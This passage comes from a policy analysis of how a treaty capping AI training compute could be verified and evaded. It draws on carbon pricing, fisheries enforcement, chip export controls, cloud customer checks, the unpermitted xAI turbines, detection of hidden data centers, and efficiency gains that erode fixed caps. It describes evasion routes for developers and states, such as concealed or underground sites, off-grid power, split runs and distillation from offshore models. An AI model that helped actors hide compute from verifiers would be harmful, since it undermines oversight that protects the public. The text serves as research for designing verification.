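The limit was mild in those years. Manufacturers generally received their allowances free, which gave them a reason to keep plants open in Europe. Allowances peaked at around €30 a tonne, became nearly worthless in 2007, and traded at between €8 and €15 after 2008. Moving a factory also means abandoning buildings and machinery, hiring a new workforce, and shipping heavy goods back to the same customers. The study is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do under a much higher price.

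An AI developer that rents chips abroad avoids most of the costs of moving a factory. Its researchers can stay where they are, and the trained model is a file they can send home over the network. A binding training limit would also be stricter than the early carbon price, because a developer couldn't exceed it by paying a few euros more. The evidence from carbon pricing applies better to companies that own large data centers, since they can't easily move their buildings and grid connections.

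### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU is now phasing out free allowances for several industries and replacing them with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. In simplified form:

charge = emissions from making the goods × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

If making 1,000 tonnes of steel caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions, the importer would owe €130,000 at €65 per tonne of emissions, before a deduction for the free allowances that European steelmakers still receive. Importers who can't supply verified emissions data must use default values.

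After a trial period in which importers only had to report, the charging phase began on January 1, 2026. Importers are due to start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports, so there is no evidence yet of the system's effect on leakage.

A similar charge on foreign-trained models would have to be very large. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that used 694 GWh would cost about $52 million in electricity at the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States. They estimate that a single 100 MW data center with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so even a charge several times the electricity bill might not deter a developer. Member states also could not collect the charge at the border, because users reach the models over the internet. They would instead have to ban the sale of such models and enforce the ban against the companies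 that offer them.

### Flags, ports and import bans in fishing

An AI company that moved its headquarters to escape a treaty would be doing much the same thing as a fishing boat owner who uses a flag of convenience. On the high seas, a fishing boat is subject mainly to the laws of the country where it is registered, so an owner who dislikes a catch limit can register the boat in a country that has not accepted the limit or does not enforce it. Fishery regulators have long dealt with this practice.

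Other countries can respond when the boat needs a port or a buyer. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, a foreign fishing boat must ask permission before entering port. The port state can inspect it, and must refuse entry or services such as refueling if there is sufficient proof of illegal fishing. These controls don't work if the boat can land its catch in a country that has not joined.

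The EU puts pressure on the flag state itself. Since 2010, most sea-caught fish entering the EU has needed a certificate from the country whose flag the boat flies. If that country fails to police its fleet, the EU issues a warning (a "yellow card") and may then ban imports of its catch (a "red card"). The EU banned the catch of Sri Lanka, a large supplier of tuna and swordfish to Europe, in 2015 and lifted the ban in 2016 after the country strengthened its laws and its monitoring of boats on the high seas. Thailand reformed its fishing laws while under a warning from 2015 to 2019. Cambodia, which had little fish trade with the EU to lose, was still under a ban a decade after the EU imposed it in 2014.

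These cases show governments changing their rules to keep access to a valuable market. They are weaker evidence that illegal fishing fell, because a country can satisfy the EU with new laws and inspections before anyone knows how much its boats' behavior has changed.

### Withholding chips

Nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which makes them the closest thing in AI to a chokepoint. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory.

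Export permits can already restrict a site more tightly than its power supply does. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements would let the companies behind Stargate UAE acquire about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If each chip matched 2.5 H100s, as the GB200 does, the yearly total would be 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what the site's first 200 MW will support. To reach the 2 million H100-equivalents projected for 2028, the site would need much faster chips or a larger quota.

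Some chips get past the controls, however. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At Nusajaya's overall cost of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, that sum would pay for about 98,000 of them. If they all ended up in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Export controls also don't affect chips that a country already has. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a seller can't control how a buyer uses a chip after it is exported, although governments can punish an illegal resale if they detect it.

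### Cutting off rented computing

Rented chips are easier to control, provided the cloud company cooperates. Heim and Egan note that cloud providers already record each customer's computing use for billing and can shut off access at any time. When they wrote, US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not legally buy. They recommend that providers verify the identity of any customer whose use exceeds a threshold and refuse large amounts of computing to companies on a government blacklist.

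A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that would let providers find out which heavy users they have in common without exchanging full customer lists.

Treaty members could apply such rules to their own cloud companies' foreign sites, so an American provider would have to report a large training run in Malaysia. They would have less power over a local provider. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might turn to less regulated countries and cloud companies might shift business to foreign entities. The members' strongest threat against an uncooperative provider would be to stop selling it chips.

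### Proving where a model was trained

Refusing to buy models trained outside the treaty would require a way to identify them. Buyers cannot tell from a model's weights which country it was trained in or how much electricity the training used. They would have to rely on certificates, as buyers of imported fish do, and sellers would have to qualify for them.

Re-running random segments of the training could confirm the declared work, but not where it took place. The developer would also have to record which chips did each part, so the verifier could check the meters at the named sites. To confirm a chip's location, the verifier could send it a message that only that chip could sign and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km away. This method requires a secret key that nobody can copy from the chip, and it shows only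 where the chip is.

A developer could still evade the limit by training a large model abroad and using its outputs to train a smaller one at a certified site. The records of the second run would be genuine, so the verifier would have to ask where the training data came from, as it would with text generated for reinforcement learning.

A sales ban would deter a company that depends on customers in member states. It would do much less to deter a government that wanted a model for its own military, or a company that used one only for internal research. It would also fail if the developer published the weights, since people in member states could download them.

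### The states whose membership matters

The United States and China would both have to join the agreement. The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing. China makes its own chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land to run all it can produce.

But an agreement between those two alone would leave too much computing outside. In 2025 they had 75% and 14% of the capacity in advanced clusters, which leaves about 11% for other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the same shares apply to that total, other countries have about 1.9 million, more than six times the 289,000 needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

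Countries that host large sites would need meters too, starting with Malaysia and the UAE and extending to India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and others when their projects open. Staying out could be profitable, because a limit among members would make unrestricted computing more valuable. Members would need something to offer or withhold to persuade these countries to join. Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, are therefore more important to the agreement than their own data centers would make them. If those two countries and the United States allowed chips to go only to sites that accepted meters and inspections, a host country would have to accept the limit in practice even if it never signed the treaty.

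That arrangement could plausibly cover runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, which need hundreds of thousands of chips, but it could not secure a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. About 290 H100s can reach that level in 100 days, for roughly $9 million at Nusajaya's prices, and the chips already sold around the world could do a great many such runs.

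## Private generation and undeclared data centers

Some computing may go unmetered even in a country that has joined the agreement. A declared data center may run partly on its own generators, in which case the utility's records show only part of the electricity it uses. Inspectors can solve that problem by metering every supply that enters the computing halls. But they have to find an undeclared data center before they can meter it.

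### Power plants behind the meter

Electricity that a data center generates on its own site never passes through the utility's meter, so the industry calls it behind-the-meter generation. In the United States, developers had announced about 90 GW of such plants by June 2026 and more than 100 GW by October, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026). Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that 4.9 GW is in operation and 15.8 GW is under construction. A private plant usually costs more than a grid connection, but developers may wait up to a decade for the connection.

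Many of these plants may never exist. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 GW in development in August 2026, far more than Thomas did, but only 16.9 GW under construction. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracked American projects by satellite and found that developers had started clearing land or building at about a fifth of them. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It adds that a grid connection is still the preferred option for most data centers.

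The plants already running could support a lot of training. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than demand for a reliable supply, so 4.9 GW of generators could serve about 2.9 to 3.8 GW of load. That is at least ten times the 289 MW needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days with H100s.

President Trump has promoted a plan for data centers that power themselves, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such policies could normalize off-grid generation. If that happened, a verifier could no longer treat a missing grid connection as a warning sign.

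### The turbines near Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, installed far more generators at its data centers than its permits or public statements covered. It sought permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first large site in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recounts that aerial photographs showed 35 there in spring 2025. The local utility was supplying 150 MW at the time, and its electricity records would have left out whatever the turbines produced. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* adds that thermal images showed more than 30 of them in use. The county approved 15 turbines that July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

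The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* reports that the data center runs independently of the grid. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that xAI acknowledged 27 turbines without permits in January 2026. Taft's *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 46 by early May, and Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put it at 59 in July.

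A spreadsheet that xAI's consultant sent to state regulators lists the power output of each turbine. Taft calculates from it that xAI had added more than 500 MW since mid-March. At 1 kW per chip and 40% utilization, 500 MW of H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days without drawing power from the grid.

The company and its regulators disagreed about whether the turbines needed permits. Mississippi officials exempted them because they stood on trailers, although the US Environmental Protection Agency had ruled in January that such turbines need permits. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that a thermal camera on a drone recorded more than a dozen of the turbines running nearly two weeks after the ruling. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to dismiss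 a lawsuit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

Outsiders discovered the extra turbines because an advocacy group could charter a plane and request official emails, and journalists could fly a drone nearby. A verifier could not rely on these methods in a country that closes its airspace and keeps its records secret.

### Metering every supply

At a declared site, the verifier can avoid counting generators by placing meters where the power cables enter the computing halls. A second set of meters on the sources provides a check:

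electricity entering the halls = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports to the grid − other uses and losses

If the two sides differ by more than the meters' error, electricity is reaching or leaving the halls by a route the verifier doesn't know about. Inspectors would have to trace every cable into the halls, which is easiest while the building is under construction. They would also have to include the diesel generators that large data centers keep for power cuts.

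Gas bills offer another check because the gas supplier, like an electric utility, keeps its own record of sales. *Elon Musk Reportedly Doing Something Horrid to Power His AI Data Center* (Wilkins, 2025) mentions that the Memphis utility had signed a gas contract with xAI as well as electricity contracts.

The gas check is coarse, however, because generators differ in efficiency. Gas containing 1,000 GWh of heat yields 300 GWh of electricity in a turbine that is 30% efficient and 400 GWh in one that is 40% efficient. An operator who claimed the lower efficiency but achieved the higher one could hide 100 GWh, enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. The verifier would have to test the turbines to narrow the range.

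Spare generating capacity also makes it easier to exceed a declared load. A site that declares 100 MW might legitimately have 170 MW of turbines. Its operator could then add up to 70 MW of chips without installing another generator, though it would give up its reserve and would probably need more cooling. Counting turbines from the air therefore can't replace metering the data halls.

### What an undeclared site leaves to find

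A data center that generates its own power still needs fuel, and supplying that fuel leaves traces. A large gas plant needs a pipeline connection. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 10 MW site would need about 60,000 liters a day, or two tanker truckloads.

Official documents often reveal a private power plant before it starts running. Thomas tracks these plants through air permits, company filings and county site plans, and found one in West Jordan, Utah, that had started up with almost no media attention. It is one of the largest private plants now powering data centers in the country. These documents exist because the developers had no reason to hide their plants. A government that wanted a secret data center could avoid issuing permits or label the plant as something else.

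Turbine orders are harder to disguise. Three manufacturers lead the market, and Martos reports that they have growing backlogs and delivery times of several years. If they disclosed their customers, a verifier could track large turbines much as it could track chips. But the shortage is pushing developers toward piston engines and turbines derived from aircraft engines, so a verifier would have to track more kinds of equipment. Some developers use truck-mounted generators, which they can move.

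Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to release. Generating the power on site adds more heat. A turbine with 35% efficiency burns almost 29 MW of gas to deliver 10 MW of electricity, and all of that energy eventually leaves the site as heat. An operator who avoids the grid to stay out of the utility's records therefore releases nearly three times as much heat on site as one who buys the same power.

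Satellite images can show the equipment that releases this heat. In images with a resolution of 50 centimeters, the Federation of American Scientists could identify rows of turbines from their round exhaust stacks, and cooling towers from their large fans. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so one set covering all of Malaysia would cost about $5 million, and more for sharper images.

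Recognizing a data center in satellite images is harder than buying the images. The Federation of American Scientists found them useful for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. Images can also correct a company's account. A developer in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but images suggest that the frame was only nearing completion around August. Images are less precise for estimating capacity. Estimates based on the cooling equipment at Colossus 1 ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

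### How size affects detection

Whether anyone finds an undeclared site depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, assuming the operator does not try to hide the site. The training times in the table assume 40% utilization on H100s.

| Size | Visible cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
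| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Little else of its size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | A hospital, hotel or cold store | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 (100 kW) | Small outdoor condensers | A shipping container with air conditioning | 289 days | About 790 years |

A 10 MW data center has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. Its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. The cooling units of a 100 kW data center look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of all American commercial buildings.

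An image classifier by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test images and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a precise cutoff, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. False positives would also matter in a nationwide search. If the classifier mistook one in a thousand buildings for a data center, a country with five million buildings would produce 5,000 false leads.

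Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centers. A data center's power use is high and steady, whereas most commercial buildings use more by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a verifier looking for data centers of that size would have to inspect a list of candidates, but the list would be short enough to work through. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers exceed 100 kW, and millions of ordinary American businesses draw similar amounts of power.

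### Sites that hide

An operator who expects a search can defeat several of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it relatively easy to escape power monitoring at any size, because the operator can generate electricity off the grid. Cooling equipment on a small building would look suspicious, so the operator could put the chips inside a large factory, where cooling towers are common. A state can also ban aircraft from flying over the site, although it can't keep satellites away.

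Building a data center underground would hide it from cameras. Nearby sensors might detect vibrations from the cooling machinery, but inspectors would first need a reason to place sensors there, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. Internet traffic would reveal little, since most of the data that chips exchange during training stays inside the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier cannot rule out actively concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 289 days. If they are right, a determined state might break even the most permissive of the proposed limits within a year.

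Sales records provide a rough upper limit on how much computing could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, but they would need about a gigawatt of power, which would be extremely hard to hide.

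Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the sites Epoch AI had located held only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's own estimate of its coverage is higher, but it still leaves out more than half of the world's computing capacity.

### The search for cryptocurrency miners

Governments have already tried to find one kind of unwanted computing on a large scale, Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized chips day and night to solve numerical puzzles, and the Bitcoin network pays those who succeed. Like AI data centers, mines draw steady power and give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Some could draw up to 500 MW.

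China once hosted most of the world's Bitcoin mining and moved to ban it in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from the internet addresses of miners in several large mining pools, which combine their members' computing. China's share fell from 46% in April that year to zero in July and August, then returned to about 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought many had probably kept working in secret and routed their connections through other countries. If so, mining in China fell much less than the estimates showed, because many miners were hiding their location.

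Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, has found many cryptocurrency miners, but its method may not work for AI. Mining is legal in Malaysia, but many miners steal electricity by bypassing the meter. In November 2025 the energy ministry said that the utility had found 13,827 premises mining with stolen power since 2020 and had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). That is roughly $80,000 per site. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a site that operated for a year would have drawn about 90 kW on average, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect a data center to have no distinctive signature.

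These small sites were found because they stole electricity. A utility can compare the power leaving a local substation with the total on its customers' meters. If the customers' total is too low, someone on that part of the network is bypassing a meter. Tenaga Nasional has installed meters at substations for this purpose, and search teams have also used drones with thermal cameras.

The heat a building gives off may not show what it is being used for. In 2021, police in the English Midlands raided a building they believed to be a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity.

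Someone hiding an AI data center would have little reason to steal power, since the electricity costs far less than the chips. If the operator paid its bills under the name of a cold-storage company, the substation's total would match the sum of its customers' meters. Bitcoin miners also have to connect to the network to earn anything, whereas a developer can train a model offline. Small AI sites would therefore be harder to find than the mining sites in Malaysia. But the Malaysian searches also show that a crackdown can leave thousands of sites running, even when the utility loses money on every one.

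### Fishing boats missing from public tracking

A register of declared sites can't show how many sites are missing from it. Fisheries researchers faced the same problem with the automatic identification system, in which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Many fishing boats don't carry the equipment, and crews can switch it off.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) checked the broadcasts against satellite images from 2017 to 2021. Radar detects a metal hull through clouds and at night, whether or not the ship broadcasts. The researchers trained software to find vessels in the images, classified them as fishing or other vessels, and matched them with the broadcast positions. They estimated that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels, and 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels,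 did not appear in public tracking.

Most of the missing boats may have been operating legally, because many countries don't require small or medium-sized boats to broadcast. But radar showed that about seven in ten industrial fishing vessels were in Asia and only one in ten in Europe, while the broadcasts had suggested that the two had similar amounts of industrial fishing. If some countries strictly enforced declarations of data centers and others did not, a register could similarly make the strict countries appear to have most of the world's computing.

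A verifier could copy the method by examining every large building in randomly chosen areas and calculating what share of the data centers it found were in the register. If the register listed 45 of 50, about a tenth of sites of that size would probably be missing elsewhere too. However, a data center is much harder to spot among other buildings than a ship is on open water. Just as radar misses the smallest boats, the estimate would leave out data centers too small to recognize, as well as any that their operators had disguised.

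### Using power records and chip records together

Electricity records can shorten the list of places to inspect when the target is a site above about 10 MW that buys its power from the grid. They don't depend on satellite images, so a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse may still stand out because of its steady load. At around 1 MW, the records would help only if other evidence had already narrowed the search to a town or a company. At 100 kW, they are practically useless unless the operator is stealing electricity.

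Whether detecting only the larger sites is enough depends on the compute limit. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a few years, a developer would have to build a site larger than 10 MW or divide the run among many sites. But a developer could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks at a site too small to stand out.

Chip records remain more useful than electricity metering for small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, so inspectors could monitor that supply too. If tracking failed, governments could stop production as a last resort. Tracking would not recover chips that had disappeared before the agreement, but those would wear out and fall behind newer chips.

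A verifier would do best with both kinds of records, because they provide different information. Suppose factory and sales records show that a country received 500,000 H100s, but inspectors count only 450,000 at its declared sites. The verifier knows that 50,000 chips are missing and that running them would take about 50 MW. If they are all in one place, the verifier has a fair chance of finding them with grid records and satellite images. If the owner has split them among 500 shipping containers, the verifier will probably need an informant, but it will at least know that the country's declaration is incomplete.

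## Efficiency gains and the shrinking meaning of a fixed limit

Even if inspectors found every data center and metered it accurately, the same megawatt-hour would train a better model each year, because chips, number formats, training methods and data all improve. These gains multiply:

g = yearly growth in operations per joule × yearly reduction in operations needed

If the energy needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a cap must fall to 1/gⁿ of its original value after n years to hold capability constant.

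### More operations per joule

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by 40% a year, doubling about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's overview *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still gives this rate. Meta's projected 1.9-fold gain from H100s to GB200s fits the trend, since the two chips came out about two years apart. EPRI assumes gains of 33% to 52% a year in its forecast to 2030, including some benefit from lower-precision formats.

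Lower-precision number formats improve efficiency in steps. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of AI chips grew by about 20% a year, and that reduced precision and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication added to this. If Blackwell's fourfold speedup in 4-bit format required no extra power, a developer who moved all training from 16-bit to 4-bit over three years would gain an extra 59% in efficiency each year. The real gain would be smaller, because Nvidia's 4-bit training run kept part of the work in higher precision. It would also end soon, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

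### Fewer operations for the same capability

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from OpenAI's models that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

Most estimates come from similar comparisons across many models. They are uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly factor of two to six, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds factors of four and five for two families of Meta's Llama models, with error ranges from one or two up to ten.

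Epoch AI's best guess for the efficiency gain is a factor of ten, with an 80% chance that it is between two and 50. This estimate includes post-training, for which little public data exists. One of the underlying studies assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

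Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a factor of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In the main estimate, the computation needed to run (not train) a model that achieves a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

Experiments can separate the causes better than comparisons of finished models can. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest data and recipe together cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. Patel and Han caution that their runs were too small to benefit from many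 recent inventions, and that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The historical estimates cover years in which developers also trained with more and more computation. If some methods work better in larger runs, part of the measured progress came from the growth in scale, and developers under a fixed cap would not get that part.

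Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, the design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

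Together, the studied improvements made since 2012 had cut the computation needed for the larger runs of 2023 by an estimated factor of 3,360, based on extrapolation. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both matter more in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year.

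Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow improvements in training methods. Developers under a cap already use Transformers, so they would need new ideas that help in training runs of the permitted size. They would also have trouble discovering methods whose advantages appear only in larger runs.

Epoch AI finds this argument plausible but notes that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch also notes that models improved over a recent year in which training computation grew little, which better data would explain more easily. The Rosetta Stone study had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

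*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on computing might also push researchers toward methods that make better use of small runs, which some academic laboratories already develop. Progress at small scale may have been slow partly because the richest companies had little reason to pursue it.

### How quickly the cap would have to fall

Suppose that each year chips become 40% more efficient and better methods cut the necessary computation by a factor of three. The combined annual efficiency gain, g, is then 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. To remain equally restrictive for a training run of fixed length, a 100 MW cap would have to fall to 24 MW after one year, 5.7 MW after two and 1.35 MW after three.

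The table repeats the calculation with other estimates for methods, keeping the hardware gain at 40%.

| Yearly gain from methods | Basis | g | Cap after one year | Cap after three years | Time to fall to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small runs | 2.2 | 45 MW | 9.4 MW | 35 months |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, combined estimate | 3.5 | 29 MW | 2.3 MW | 22 months |
| 3 | Illustration | 4.2 | 24 MW | 1.35 MW | 19 months |
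| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 14 | 7 MW | 36 kW | 10 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cap would fall to 10 MW within three years, and undeclared sites smaller than that are much harder to find.

Uncertainty about hardware matters much less. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap after three years would be between 1.1 and 1.6 MW across EPRI's range for hardware. A complete switch from 16-bit to 4-bit training could matter more, because a further fourfold gain would lower the cap from 1.35 MW to about 0.34 MW.

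### Engine power in European fisheries

Fishery regulators call a similar problem "effort creep", the gradual rise in what one unit of a limited input can achieve. The EU limits its fishing fleets partly by engine power. According to European Commission guidance, member states must keep their fleets within capacity ceilings, and regulators also use engine power to restrict fishing effort in particular areas. But a boat with better sonar, nets and navigation can catch more fish with the same engine.

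Many boats also have more powerful engines than their certificates state. In a 2019 study, inspectors checked 68 vessels in 14 EU member states (Changeur, *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*). Measured power exceeded certified power in 51% of the checks, and 16% of the vessels showed indirect signs of breaking the rules. Some countries had no system for checking engines. The study called misreporting a "widespread phenomenon within the sample" (quoted in Siggins, *Afloat*), but the sample was too small to show how common it was across the EU fleet.

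A later investigation by the conservation group Oceana (2025) found larger discrepancies. It examined 50 trawlers and purse seiners in the Spanish Mediterranean, of which 94% appeared to have more power than their certificates stated and a fifth exceeded the legal maximum. According to Oceanographic Magazine's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*, the boats were certified for a total of 14,393 horsepower but could produce 32,980, 2.3 times as much. Oceana campaigns for stricter fishing rules, and its sample covers only one coast.

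Journalismfund Europe reports that distributors or manufacturers manipulated documents and people tampered with engine seals after certification. It also reports that Spain raised the maximum power for Mediterranean trawlers to 665 kilowatts in 2022, which critics saw as a step away from reducing fishing effort.

The 2019 study suggested sealing engine settings or measuring power continuously. WorldPorts' *EU sets 2028 deadline for real-time monitoring of fishing-vessel engine power* reports that continuous measurement will become mandatory in January 2028, but only for vessels that authorities designate as high-risk. Those vessels will have a record of the power they use instead of a certificate, which is roughly what an electricity meter already provides at a data center. A treaty that capped the installed capacity of data centers would still have the same problem as engine certificates,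 because an operator could understate how much power its equipment can draw.

Continuous measurement does not solve effort creep, because an accurate kilowatt reading does not measure how well a boat finds fish. The problem also develops much faster in AI. If fishing power per kilowatt grew by 3% a year, it would double in about 23 years. With g at 4.2, the energy needed for a given AI capability would halve in less than six months.

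### Ways to adjust the limit

Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, like the one for the EU's carbon cap, which fell by about 14% between 2024 and 2026. With g at 4.2, an AI cap would have to fall by 76% in one year. Data center owners would resist because they would have to leave expensive equipment idle, especially if the cap also covered inference.

A schedule also requires negotiators to predict g, and any error compounds each year. If they assumed that methods would improve threefold a year but the true rate was tenfold, then after three years a developer could achieve 37 times as much under the cap as intended. If they made the opposite mistake, the cap would be 37 times stricter than necessary. Either error would give some parties a reason to reopen the treaty.

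Another option is to restate the limit in FLOP. More efficient chips would not loosen it, because the verifier would reduce the energy allowance for each new chip generation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that needs 694 GWh on H100s would need about 253 GWh after three years of 40% annual efficiency gains. But better training methods would still weaken the limit. If they improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same three years to stay equally strict.

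The United States would have more reason than China to oppose this change, because it would lose the advantage of its more efficient chips. The verifier would need to inspect operators' chips, number formats and clock speeds for the conversion, and operators in both countries might object.

A committee could adjust the limit as new evidence arrived. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act lets regulators update its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no formula for doing so. A proposal Ansari cites would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Raising the threshold may suit a law meant to identify the most advanced models, but a treaty that aims to hold capability fixed would need to lower its limit. Companies planning runs just below the current limit would lobby against a reduction, and under a consensus rule a single government could block it. Negotiators could shift the burden to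 opponents of a reduction by making the limit fall automatically unless members voted to keep it.

The committee would have to measure progress in training methods, but the leading companies keep their methods secret. It could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year at a larger scale, though that would reveal only the progress from published methods. To include unpublished methods, the committee would need companies to report how much computation they needed to reach set scores on agreed tests, and the companies would have an incentive to understate their progress.

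Controls on new chips would address only the hardware part of the problem. If members stopped all sales of more efficient chips, g would drop from 4.2 to 3, and the 100 MW cap would have to fall to 3.7 MW in three years instead of 1.35 MW. Chipmakers would oppose such a ban, as would companies that run finished models and want to spend less on electricity. The verifier would need to test the efficiency of each new chip design and count the chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for advanced AI chips infeasible today, but expect them to become feasible if the computation needed for a violation falls far enough that simpler chips suffice.

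### The case for a fixed cap

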